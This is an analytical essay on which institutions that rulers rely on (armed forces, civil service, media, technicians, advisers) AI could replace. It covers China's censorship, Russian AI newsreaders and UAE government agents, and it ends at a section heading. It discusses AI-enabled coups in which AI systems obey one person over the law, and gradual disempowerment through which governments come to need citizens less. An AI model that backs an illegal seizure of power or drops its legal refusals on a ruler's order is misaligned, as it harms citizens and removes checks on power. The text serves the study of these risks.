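# Which Groups Rulers Depend On Could Be Replaced by AI, and in What Order

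## What pillars of support are and how to tell whether AI can replace one

In the study of nonviolent resistance, a pillar of support is a group or institution whose cooperation a ruler needs to stay in power, such as the army, the police, the civil service or the state broadcaster. Rulers rely on other people to collect taxes, guard prisons, read the news and keep power stations running. If enough of those people stop at once, the ruler's orders have little effect. Artificial intelligence (AI) may weaken this dependence, because software and robots have begun to do some of the same work.

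The idea owes most to the American political theorist Gene Sharp. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) traced the power of rulers to six sources outside themselves: authority (people's belief that the ruler has a right to command), human resources, skills and knowledge, intangible factors such as habits of obedience, material resources, and sanctions (the means of punishment). All six depend on cooperation, even punishment, since somebody has to make the arrests. Noncooperation, or refusing to work, obey, pay or serve, therefore thwarts a ruler in proportion to how many people and institutions refuse and how much the ruler depends on them. Resistance movements try to increase the number who refuse, whereas AI would reduce the ruler's dependence on them. Sharp added that more detailed control takes more helpers, but software might let a ruler keep detailed control with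 fewer.

Robert Helvey, a retired US Army infantry officer, used the phrase "pillars of support" in *On Strategic Nonviolent Conflict* (2004) for the organisations through which Sharp's six sources of power reach the ruler. Organisations matter more than individuals here because, although people hold the power, they use it much more effectively when they act together as a police force, a union or a civil service, according to training material from the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict. *Pillars of Support* (Popovic, Djinovic and colleagues, 2007) lists the police, the military, the courts and electoral commission, civil servants, schools, organised religion, state-controlled media and business. A slightly different set of six pillars is more useful for the question of AI.

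| Pillar | What its people do for a ruler | What refusal looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces and police | Arrest, guard, disperse and fight | Units stay in barracks, ignore orders or change sides |
| Civil administration | Keep registers, pay salaries, apply rules | Officials work slowly, leak or resign |
| Production and taxes | Produce the goods and the revenue | Strikes, boycotts, unpaid taxes |
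| Media | Broadcast the official version and suppress others | Journalists resign or contradict it on air |
| Technical maintenance | Keep networks, power grids, weapons and software working | Repairs wait, systems fail at bad moments |
| Elite advisers | Plan, warn, negotiate, bring other powerful people along | Ministers and allies withhold advice or back a rival |

The table leaves out schools and churches because they mostly give a ruler legitimacy and habitual obedience, and it is hard to say what automating those would mean. It includes the courts under civil administration. Technicians and advisers have their own rows because automation makes rulers depend more on them to keep the machines working and help decide what the machines are for.

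### Two arguments that AI could end the dependence

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research institute that studies advanced AI, argues that AI could remove the need for human support in a coup. A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, often from inside the state. Today military force needs soldiers, government needs officials and the economy needs workers, which spreads power through society. Sufficiently advanced AI could do all three kinds of work. If those systems had what the report calls singular loyalty, obeying one person or small group instead of the law, a plotter would no longer have to win anyone over. Strikes and civil disobedience after the coup might also fail, because AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could later replace even the allies who had helped.

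Machines might need to make up only a small part of an army for a coup to succeed. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson drew on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh about how military coups succeed. Singh argues that no one in the military wants a bloodbath among fellow soldiers, so each unit tries to end up on the winning side. The plotters' main task is therefore to convince everyone that the outcome is already settled, which is why they have often captured the radio station first. Davidson concluded that a tenth of the forces could be enough if the other nine tenths stood aside.

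This may not fully carry over to robots. In Singh's theory, the nine tenths hold back partly because they are reluctant to kill comrades, and soldiers may be much less reluctant to destroy machines. Nobody has any evidence on this yet.

After seizing the buildings, coup leaders also need the rest of society to cooperate. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government because dissatisfaction was so wide. It needed other parts of society to cooperate for the country to function well, and they increasingly refused. Davidson suggested that powerful AI might replace the people whose cooperation such a government needs. This would also matter in an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the checks on the office one at a time. Such leaders now need a broad coalition of helpers and have to offer it some plausible ideology, which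 limits what they can ask for, whereas a leader with AI staff could ask for more.

Forethought explicitly limited its argument to AI that beats top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and other skills useful for taking power, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025, existing systems were far from all of this. Progress since then, as of December 2026, differs from pillar to pillar, so the argument needs to be checked for each one separately.

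The other argument, made by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) in *Gradual Disempowerment*, does not involve a plotter. They argue that states serve their people tolerably well partly because people vote, but perhaps more because states have needed citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A state that needs educated workers and willing soldiers has reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Autocracies are under weaker pressure of the same kind, since even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. Those people can refuse orders, and they have families and neighbours, so a government cannot do too much harm to the population it recruits from.

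If AI systems come to produce much of a country's output, tax revenue would come from their profits instead of from wages. If they also do the policing and the paperwork, governments would need fewer humans to carry out orders. Governments would have ordinary motives for each step, since rival states are automating, machines are cheaper, and an AI system under proper control does not take bribes or build up its own power base. Elections could continue, and services might even improve for a while. But because the government would need its people less, it would lose less by cutting back civil liberties than governments do now.

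Dependence clearly does not fully explain how governments treat people. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom do no paid work and no military service, largely because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that votes bind a government only while ignoring them has consequences, and that those consequences weaken as the government needs people less. This is plausible, but it is a prediction. They remark that the implicit pressure is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen it absent. The closest thing to a test comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their people.

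A seizure of power needs someone who intends it, while slow erosion can happen without anyone wanting the result. A seizure breaks the law and can be over in a night. Erosion proceeds through budgets and procurement, and every step can be lawful and popular. The two also depend on different pillars. The armed forces matter most for a seizure, and automating part of them might be enough. Erosion works mainly through production and taxes, where partial automation changes less, because a state that still depends on taxing wages has a reason to keep people working and paying. Each makes the other easier, though. A junta that can run the country without its workers avoids the trouble the Ghanaian officers had, and a population the state no longer needs has little to withhold if someone tries to take power by force.

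### Watching people and replacing them

Both arguments are about replacement, but much of what governments now do with AI is not replacement. *The AI Autocrat* (2026), by the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier, distinguishes the two. It begins with Marina Ovsyannikova, a Russian television editor who ran onto the set of the evening news in March 2022 with a sign against the war in Ukraine, and compares her with the growing number of AI-generated presenters at the Russian network RT, who cannot protest. This is substitution, in which a machine does the work of a person who could have refused, so that person is no longer needed.

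Monitoring leaves the person in the job and uses a machine to help the ruler find and punish refusal sooner. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky 2026) gives the example of China's Zero Trust system, which compared records across more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

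The officials could push back because the state still needed them to do their jobs. Monitoring had made their disloyalty more visible but had not made them less necessary. If software had replaced them, the department would have had no officials to complain.

Autocrats have reason to want both monitoring and substitution. Gunitsky writes that they have long had to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, because a general good enough to win wars is also well placed to stage a coup, so dictators often promote mediocre people and then govern badly. Monitoring would let them trust competent people a little more. They could do without those people if AI replaced them, but only if the AI obeyed the ruler ahead of the law. Even then, Gunitsky thinks they would always need a small staff of engineers.

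Monitoring can weaken officials' ability to resist a ruler even when it replaces none of them. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants have been able to resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do, and that AI is closing this gap by merging records that used to sit in separate systems. An official who once used procedure to stall a bad order may now be detected. But somebody still has to act on the data. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, writes that "seeing is not enforcing" and points out that the henchmen who do the enforcing can shirk, defect or disobey like anyone else. A regime with perfect monitoring therefore still depends on its pillars of support if it has not replaced the people in them.

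### How many people it takes to stop a function

Substitution seldom brings the number of people down to zero, so it helps to count. Say that a function has N staff and needs m of them to keep going. If k people refuse, N − k are still at work, and the function stops as soon as that number drops below m. The smallest k that achieves this is

N − m + 1

and a group of that size is the blocking group, the smallest number of people whose refusal would stop the function.

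Suppose a tax administration has 10,000 staff and needs 8,000 of them to operate. It can cope if 2,000 walk out but not if 2,001 do, so the blocking group is 2,001. If the government then automates most of the work and keeps 300 staff, of whom it needs 200, the blocking group shrinks to 101.

Fewer people can now stop the function, but this mostly doesn't make rulers easier to check. To be safe from a stoppage, the government used to need 8,000 people it could count on. Now it needs 200, so with the same budget it can spend forty times as much on each person's loyalty. A security service can also manage to watch 300 people closely. Finding 101 replacements is easier than finding 2,001, unless the skills are very rare.

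The share of staff who must refuse before the function stops has also risen, from a fifth to just over a third. Suppose each employee independently has a one in four chance of refusing. In the old administration, about 2,500 people would refuse, give or take a hundred, and the function would certainly stop. In the new one, the expected number is 75, and the chance of reaching the 101 needed to stop the function is below one in a thousand.

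Real people watch each other when they decide, and one resignation can set off the next. A team of 300 who all know one another might agree over a few dinners to refuse, which 10,000 strangers could not do. This has the opposite effect to the one above, and it is not obvious which is stronger.

The formula alone makes rulers look more secure than they are, for two further reasons. First, the blocking group shrinks when an administration cuts its spare staff. If it has 300 employees and needs 290, the blocking group is 11. Second, staff are not interchangeable. If only five of the 300 know how to restart the central system after a failure, and restarting it takes four of them, then two of the five can keep it down. For any function made up of different roles, one has to calculate the blocking group for each role and take the smallest.

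Replacing people with AI changes N and m in the formula. Using AI to monitor them changes neither number, so the blocking group stays the same size, but monitoring makes each person less likely to dare to join it.

### Four questions to ask of any pillar

Whether AI can replace a particular pillar comes down to four questions.

1. What did the people in it do for the ruler?
2. How much of that does AI do now?
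3. Who remains?
4. What would it cost the ruler if those who remain refused?

Most jobs combine several services, so AI can take over part of a job while the ruler still depends on the people who do it. A conscript fights, but also ties the army to the families conscripts come from. An adviser provides analysis, as a language model can, but may also bring the support of a province or a business clan.

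AI's present share includes only work that machines already do in service, at scale, without a person doing the hard part. A minister's announcement doesn't count because it shows only intent, nor does a successful trial, which shows only that machines can do the work. Work done by remotely operated machines doesn't count either, because the human operator is safer but can still refuse.

The residual staff are the people a function still needs after everything that can be automated has been. They include people who are not on its payroll, such as a foreign supplier's technicians. The blocking group needs to be counted among all of these people.

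How much a refusal to work harms a ruler depends largely on how soon the damage arrives. A government can survive a week without newsreaders by playing recorded music, but it might not survive a week without anyone running the electricity grid. If the damage takes months, the ruler has time to hire and train replacements, but if it arrives within hours, even a handful of people have leverage.

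## How far AI has replaced censors and newsreaders in China and Russia

The media look the easiest of the six pillars to automate. Censors and newsreaders do their work through screens, so software can replace them without robots. Most of the evidence on censorship comes from China, and most of the evidence on AI newsreaders comes from Russia.

### How many people censor and post in China

Published figures for China's censorship workforce count different jobs in different years. The best known is two million, which the *Beijing News* reported in October 2013. According to the BBC's *China employs two million microblog monitors state media say*, these workers were "internet opinion analysts" on state and commercial payrolls. They searched microblogs for criticism of their clients and wrote reports about it, but were not required to delete posts.

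Private companies do most of the deleting, because Chinese law makes platforms liable for what their users publish. An anonymous researcher counted more than 1.73 million censorship-related job advertisements between 2015 and 2022 for the Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (2025). The number of people hired could be higher or lower, because one advertisement can fill several jobs or none, and many of the early ones were for editors or website managers who would also censor. By 2018 most were for full-time censors. Batke and Edelson's *Service-Level Censorship* cites a 2019 Chinese press report that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, had more than 3,000 censors in one city.

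Content reviewers have little to bargain with. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) examines 100 advertisements for these jobs from 2025. Most required little more than a bachelor's degree and basic computer skills, and the most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). More than 3,000 staffing firms have recruited such workers. Only about 1% of the advertisements in the Open Technology Fund's data required Communist Party membership, so employers do not seem to have relied much on the reviewers' loyalty.

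Other people write posts on the government's behalf. Chinese internet users call them the "50-cent party", after what they supposedly earn per comment. King, Pan and Roberts estimated in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017) that the government fabricates about 448 million comments a year. Most praise China or the party's revolutionary history and avoid arguing with critics. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), they had found that censors left much criticism online and concentrated on posts that might bring people together to act. If the government's aim is to change the subject and keep people from organizing, software could take over the writing without having to win arguments.

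### How a platform censors a post

Suppose a user writes about a protest outside a factory. The post can pass through five stages, although the details differ between companies.

1. A keyword filter compares the post with a list of banned terms. Some terms matter only in combination. A censor at a large search engine explained in 2024 that "concentration camp" is not sensitive until it appears with "Xinjiang". The software then deletes the post, hides it or passes it on.
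2. A classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples, estimates how likely the post is to break the rules. Classifiers also cover images, sound and video. Depending on the score, the system blocks the post, limits how many people see it or puts it in a queue.
3. A language model reads the post for its meaning. It can follow rules in ordinary language, so it has a better chance of telling a complaint about wages from a call to gather at the factory gate.
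4. Human reviewers judge what the software could not settle. The search-engine censor said that frontline reviewers inspect more than 10,000 items a day, which leaves about three seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. Companies use the reviewers' decisions to improve the software.
5. Officials send instructions that override all of this. In August 2023 they told platforms to remove the songs, videos and merchandise of a band called Slap, but to leave up posts that criticised it.

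The Chinese government does not give companies a complete list of banned words. Batke and Edelson point out that companies could use such a list to excuse leaving up anything that wasn't on it. Without one, nervous companies delete more than they have to.

Keyword filters and classifiers did much of the bulk screening before language models arrived. Evidence that language models have joined them is more recent. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked dataset of 133,000 items, with prompts for a language model to sort content into 38 categories and rank its sensitivity. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, said a model trained this way would make control more efficient and fine-grained. Nobody knows who made the dataset, so it is evidence of preparation, not of use on any particular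 platform.

There is firmer evidence that AI is in use at Baidu, China's largest search company. According to Ryan and colleagues, Baidu sells other companies a censorship service that runs on its Ernie language models and sends borderline cases to human reviewers. Much of what is known about how well the service works comes from Baidu's own marketing. Ryan and colleagues concluded in December 2025 that AI now does much of the online censorship in China, but they did not give a percentage.

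A language model can reduce the number of reviewers a platform needs even if it can't judge every post. If a platform's filters flag 10 million posts a day and one reviewer can handle 10,000, the platform needs 1,000 reviewers on duty. If a language model handles nine tenths of the flagged posts, the platform needs only 100.

It is unclear whether the number of reviewers in China has fallen yet. The Open Technology Fund's researcher found no evidence that advances in text or image analysis had much effect on hiring, but the data ends in 2022, before language models were good enough to affect this work. Companies were still advertising for reviewers in 2025, though a sample of 100 advertisements cannot show whether they wanted more or fewer. The clearest case of substitution is outside China. TikTok laid off about 500 people, most of them in Malaysia, as it moved from human to AI moderation,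 according to Tech.co's *AI Moderation Leads to Layoffs at TikTok*.

A platform without any human reviewers would still have managers, who don't always follow government orders. The social scientist Blake Miller examined internal chat logs from Weibo, a microblogging site, and found that platforms disobey some government directives because lively discussions keep users on the site. The authorities have also tried to automate their checks on platforms. In 2020 the internet regulator hired a research institute to build a system that would post forbidden material on commercial platforms and test how they responded. The state needs this monitoring because it still depends on the companies. The political scientist Lynette Ong argues in *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (2026) that online censorship in China works because the party has co-opted profit-seeking firms, which have technical skills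 the state lacks.

### What an artificial newsreader removes

In March 2022, Marina Ovsyannikova protested against the war for a few seconds during a Russian state television news broadcast. The newsreader kept reading and the channel cut to other footage, but millions of viewers learned that somebody inside state television thought the news was false. State television is useful to a ruler partly because it makes support look universal, and people who privately disagree may conclude that they are alone. A refusal on air weakens that impression, even if the programme resumes at once.

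A walkout by many broadcasters can do more, at least for a while. In August 2020, staff at Belarusian state television walked out after a disputed presidential election, and Alexander Lukashenko brought in Russian crews to help keep the channels running. For that he needed a friendly neighbour with trained people to spare. With AI presenters, he could have replaced the on-camera staff without Russia's help.

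Margarita Simonyan, the editor-in-chief of RT, said in a November 2024 interview that many of its anchors are artificial, with invented faces and voices. According to the translation in Meduza's *At the Margaritas of madness* (2024), she said that they need no salary or insurance, don't telephone in tears in the middle of the night and won't get arrested. These reasons are mostly about cost and convenience, and only partly about politics. On another occasion she spoke of a "significant proportion" of presenters, but neither statement gives a figure, and Techdirt's *Editor-in-Chief of RT, Russia’s Main Propaganda Network, Says Many of Its Presenters* (2024) treats the claim with some doubt. RT broadcasts mainly to foreign audiences, so its artificial anchors do not replace the newsreaders whose refusal would worry the Kremlin most.

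Some Russian channels have also tried artificial presenters, mostly for lighter programmes. The Ministry of Defence's channel, Zvezda, airs a weekly satirical show hosted by an AI avatar called Natasha. The channel advertises that a neural network also picks the topics, according to 404 Media's *Russian State TV Launches AI-Generated News Satire Show*. MTV Lebanon reported that another channel, Svoye TV, introduced an artificial weather presenter but planned to keep its forecasts with a human one. China's state news agency, Xinhua, launched an English-language AI anchor in 2018, so factors other than the technology have probably slowed the replacement of human newsreaders.

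Ovsyannikova was an editor, so an artificial presenter would not have taken her job. It might have eliminated the live studio she ran into, although a short broadcast delay would have protected the channel almost as well. People would still have to choose the stories and approve the scripts, and an editor who wanted to protest could change the artificial presenter's script.

RT's staff already have a lot of freedom in how they use AI. Simonyan said they had produced about 100 of Vladimir Putin's speeches in English, imitating his voice. When the interviewer asked whether Putin had approved this, she said she hadn't briefed him on it.

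### Machine-written propaganda and what it achieves

Language models could write persuasive propaganda several years ago. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein, Jason Chao and colleagues tested this on 8,221 American adults. They took articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, write new articles making the same claims. Among people who had read no article on the subject, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's articles could be as persuasive as the originals when a person edited the prompts and picked out the better articles.

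The researchers asked people to read the article and measured their agreement immediately afterwards, so the experiment cannot show how long the effect lasts or whether anyone would have chosen to read such an article. But GPT-3 is primitive by the standards of 2026, so the quality of the writing is unlikely to be what limits propagandists.

Getting the text to readers has been harder. GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had built profiles of at least 117 sitting members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025). Its leaked papers also describe experiments with systems that write and post comments on their own. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, is more cautious about what the company achieved. GoLaxy was short of money and struggled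 to create fake users on Facebook, and researchers who examined its accounts found them at an early stage of development.

Ohlberg found that most commenting systems on the Chinese market still need people to run them. Administrators hand out tasks and talking points through an app, and human commenters post. One vendor lists the main features of its "smart" system as monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance, so it helps manage commenters rather than replace them. The government can also call on 20 million part-time volunteers through the Communist Youth League, so it has enough people at home. AI helps more abroad, where the government lacks people with good enough language skills.

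The accounts that OpenAI has banned provide similar evidence. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose activity revealed what officials called "cyber special operations". According to Taiwan News, these operations covered Weibo, WeChat and more than 300 foreign platforms, and hundreds of operators produced millions of posts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes a smaller case, in which people who probably worked for a private Chinese company on a provincial government contract posed as Americans and directed ChatGPT to write their posts.

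Chatbots may make commenters less important. Baidu and Weibo have both built models from the Chinese company DeepSeek into their services, so a user who searches for a sensitive topic may get the official version of events. A national standard requires developers to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. On Chinese servers, a second filter checks the conversation, and a chatbot sometimes deletes its own answer after a few seconds. The same software gives the official version and suppresses the alternatives, without a newsreader or reviewer taking part in each answer.

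State media in a chatbot's training data can also shape its answers. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers gave a language model extra training on 64,000 examples of state-scripted text. Before this training, the model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. Afterwards, it described China as democratic and mentioned the party's concept of "people's democracy". The researchers also put political questions to commercial models in two languages. Claude Sonnet's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its answers in English 68.8% of the time. Neither test measured the effect on readers' beliefs.

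### What still takes people

Censorship software has trouble with language it was not trained on. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) explains that repression makes this worse, because people who censor themselves or use coded language leave fewer examples of dissent for a classifier to learn from. Foreign posts are a poor substitute, because people who can write freely don't use the same puns and euphemisms.

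Each trick tends to work only for a time. As late as 2015, replacing a banned word with another that sounds the same kept a post online about three times longer. By 2021, Baidu and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, were checking for such homophones automatically. Law's argument also applies better to classifiers than to language models. A classifier needs many labelled examples of a new code word, while a language model may need only a one-sentence explanation, though someone still has to notice the word and write the explanation.

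Unexpected events also require human judgment. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion of "150 years old" jumped on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it, and one WeChat user found that his private joke about immortality never reached a colleague. No model could have predicted that this number would become sensitive. A few people had to decide that it was, and software could then apply their decision to everybody.

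Employers still wanted this kind of judgement in 2025, when they advertised for reviewers with "political acumen" and a strong sense for news. Those advertisements show what companies thought they needed that year, but they are weak evidence about what the best language models can do at the end of 2026. Anticipating what the leadership will dislike next week may be hard for a model, but it is also hard for graduate reviewers earning 5,000 yuan a month.

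Software and human reviewers together could not prevent the 2022 protests against China's COVID-19 lockdowns, in which people held up blank sheets of paper. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, note that deleting a post can alert people that something has happened, and that people who repeatedly encounter automated censorship may lose trust in the institutions behind it. Because human reviewers were also at work in 2022, the protests are stronger evidence of the limits of censorship in general than of the limits of automating it.

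Distrust could be a bigger problem for artificial newsreaders than for censorship software, which can delete a post whether or not anyone trusts it. Viewers have to believe a newsreader for the news to have its effect. Zvezda modelled Natasha on a real Russian journalist, Nataliya Metlina, which suggests that the channel still saw some value in a familiar face.

If China's remaining reviewers all refused to work tomorrow, platforms could set their software to remove every doubtful post, or close the comments for a few days. Users would be annoyed and the companies would lose money, but the government would still get most of the censorship it wanted. It can tolerate many wrongly deleted posts, far more easily than a tax office can tolerate wrong bills. AI is therefore probably closer to fully taking over post screening and newsreading than it is to taking over the main work of any other pillar.

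Replacing reviewers and newsreaders with AI gives rulers a limited advantage, because they could already replace most of them with other people. The officials who decide what to forbid, the executives who carry it out, the editors who approve the scripts and the engineers who tune the filters are fewer and harder to replace. If these people split into factions and sent the platforms contradictory orders, automation would not help the ruler much. It might even make things worse, because a filter would apply a strange order that 1,000 reviewers would start asking each other about.

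## Whether AI agents can replace civil servants, as the United Arab Emirates plans

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would run half of its federal government's operations within two years. An AI agent is a program that carries out a series of steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. Civil servants' work is harder to automate than censorship, where mistakes matter less.

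### What the UAE has promised and what it has deployed

The UAE government has not defined what counts as an operation, and the wording of its target has changed. In April, the target was to move half of "sectors, services, and operations" to agentic AI for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. By August, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) gave the target as half of "operations, services, and tasks". The strategy the cabinet approved on 25 November covers half of "operations, services and procedures", and Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) describes the new models only as "supported by" agentic AI. AI that supports officials would replace much less of their work than AI that makes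 decisions alone.

If a passport renewal has five steps and an AI agent does one of them, a ministry could count the renewal as converted even though officials still do the other four. Ministers would have reason to count this way, because the government will judge them partly on how fast they adopt AI. Each minister also heads the team that sets the ministry's targets and indicators, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Some government bodies are already aiming for 75% deployment of AI agents, as Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment* reported in June.

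The first services on the list fall into four broad categories: those for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. The government gave more detail in November, when it presented an assistant called mira. Saseendran (2026), in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*, lists residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare as the first areas. Mira is supposed to identify what a person needs, collect the information that government bodies already hold and prepare the documents. All federal services should be available through it by the end of 2027, but as of December 2026 the public cannot yet use it.

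Four agents started work in May 2026. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026) describes three of them as help for staff. One supports procurement teams, another finds information for customer service workers, and a third assists IT technicians. The fourth checks data and reviews taxes, and may come closer to doing an auditor's job. ADNOC, the state oil company, has more than 115 agents in departments such as finance, procurement and human resources, and its employees have built 3,000 models for their own daily tasks. A large state company can evidently use many agents for office work, but these figures don't show how many employees ADNOC could now do without.

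The UAE government plans to train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits, to use agentic AI. It expects lower operating costs, but it announced no job cuts in its April statement, and the slogan at an August workshop was "Human leads, AI enables". So far the UAE has shown that it wants to automate administration and can deploy agents in it, but not that it needs fewer officials.

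According to Gunitsky, Russia's digital development minister told a Moscow forum in 2025 that AI could replace half of government officials, "maybe slightly more". The minister was guessing at what AI could do and, unlike the UAE, set no deadline.

### Which parts of an official's work AI can do

Automating half the tasks in an office does not remove half the jobs. Monge (2026), in *Government is a messy job*, illustrates the difference with two British statements from the same week in March 2025. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that nobody should spend substantive time on a task that AI could do better, faster and to the same standard. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the number of civil servants "will go down". Monge expects fewer public jobs to disappear than headlines suggest, because much of the work is political in the broad sense that officials settle conflicts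 between interests and answer for the result.

Processing claims is the easiest part of civil servants' work to automate. Much of it is comparing a form with a register, which software could do before language models existed. Language models help with records and letters that don't fit the form. In March 2025 discipline inspectors in the Chinese city of Suihua used a DeepSeek model to analyse old-age subsidies and found payments to three dead people, according to a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. People still have to handle disputes, such as when a claimant says she has been wrongly recorded as dead.

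Drafting is nearly as easy. The UAE wants AI to halve the time it takes to develop strategies, which is plausible if most of that time goes into collecting material and writing. Somebody still has to decide the strategy's goals, but a ruler would lose little if the people who used to write the drafts refused to work.

When officials decide cases, the need for someone to be responsible is often a bigger obstacle to replacing them than AI's limited ability. In January 2019 a Shanghai court used an AI assistant called 206 at a public hearing. The assistant recorded what people said, displayed evidence and compared testimonies, but a judge still decided the case. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) defends this division of labour on the ground that AI should support officials' moral agency without taking it away. That is a good reason for a democracy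 to keep people in charge, but a ruler who wants AI to decide autonomously can ignore it.

Keeping a person in charge may also matter less than it appears to. An official who has to review 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each. They can still refuse any of them, but they have little time to spot the bad ones and usually see only the facts the software selected.

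On-site inspection is much harder to automate. A satellite image can show whether a contractor built a road, but not whether the foundations are deep enough. To inspect a warehouse, somebody has to open it, count the stock and talk to the owner. A drone can do some of this, though a person often has to fly it.

In a negotiation, AI can prepare offers and predict how the other side will respond, but the other side also wants to know that somebody will keep any promises made. A provincial governor bargains with a ministry official partly because the official can win the minister's support. An AI agent might be able to do this if everyone believed it spoke for the ruler, but the four agents the UAE launched in May have much more modest jobs.

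Signing requires legal authority but no skill, so a ruler who controls the law can let a machine do it. Until that happens, officials whose signatures are required can still block payments or other decisions after AI agents take over the rest of the work. Suppose a payments office has 900 people who process claims and needs 700 of them, and has 100 who can authorise payments and needs 40 of them. The office stops if either 201 processors or 61 authorisers refuse to work. If agents take over all the processing, nine tenths of the staff lose their leverage, but 61 authorisers can still stop the payments. The government could therefore pass its 50% target without changing the number of people needed to stop the office. If the ruler then let anyone in the palace authorise payments, the authorisers would lose most of their leverage too.

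### What happened when the United States cut its officials

In 2025 the Trump administration removed large numbers of officials without first having machines that could do their jobs. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led at first, drove many of the cuts. By the end of the year the federal government had over 200,000 fewer civilian employees than at the start. Many of those who left had accepted an offer to resign and stay on the payroll for several months.

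The government quickly tried to get some of them back. In February it dismissed staff at the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, then reversed most of the dismissals within days. The Department of Agriculture tried to rehire staff working on bird flu, whom it said it had dismissed by mistake. The Internal Revenue Service, which collects federal taxes, lost about a quarter of its staff. Damage there tends to appear more slowly, as audits are not carried out and letters go unanswered. Social Security pensions kept arriving because computers had been calculating and sending them for decades.

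AI was spreading through the government at the same time. The White House budget office told agencies in April 2025 to adopt it faster. A year later, the government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI, including 1,818 that agencies had deployed or were testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. The inventory doesn't measure how much of the departed officials' work AI took over, because one use might save a few minutes a day while another does the work of a whole office. The attempts to rehire people suggest that AI could not replace them in early 2025, though the agents of late 2026 are much more capable.

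The administration could more easily do without other officials. Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *AI in Government* that it fired independent inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside agencies, and that for months it was not clear who was accountable for DOGE's actions. A president who does not want an inspector's findings loses nothing when the inspections stop, and needs no AI to remove the inspector. Such officials can check a ruler only while the law protects their jobs, whereas officials who do work the ruler wants done have leverage of their own.

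### How officials resist, and what monitoring changes

Officials can hold back that work by doing it slowly, so that an order to cancel a newspaper's licence waits behind a backlog. They can insist on procedure by asking for the order in writing, requesting a legal opinion or sending back a form because it lacks a stamp. They can leak the plan to a journalist or to the people it would harm. They can also refuse openly, as German officials did during an attempted coup in 1920.

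The ruler can see who openly refuses, so refusing is safer in a large group. The quieter methods can work for one person alone, because working slowly looks like being overworked and insisting on procedure looks like diligence. A leaker can hide among everyone else who had the document.

Nagawa warns in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that using AI to merge officials' records could expose those who quietly delay cases or leak documents. A ministry might, for example, compare how long each official takes over similar files and find one who delays only politically sensitive cases. It might also check who had opened a leaked document. Nagawa concludes that the legal protection of civil servants needs updating for this kind of data.

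The records show what officials did but not why, so it is hard to tell those who are deliberately stalling from those who are slow or careful for other reasons. Suppose 200 of 10,000 officials are deliberately stalling, and a system catches nine in ten of them but also flags one in ten of the others. It will flag 180 officials who are stalling and 980 who are not, so fewer than one in six of those flagged are stalling. If the ruler punishes all 1,160, the administration loses many good people, and the rest learn to approve everything quickly, including mistakes.

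A ruler who mainly wants obedience might accept that. Officials can fear the system without believing it is accurate. Nagawa's argument is therefore strongest for the quiet methods, which a frightened official can stop using. It is weaker for open refusal, which was never hidden, although monitoring might help a ruler stop people from organising it.

Replacing civil servants would remove the people who could stall or leak, but might not remove every obstacle. An agent that its developers trained to follow the law might also require a legal basis before cancelling a newspaper's licence. The ruler would need an agent loyal to no one else, or at least engineers willing to change what it refuses to do.

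### How Chinese officials resisted Zero Trust

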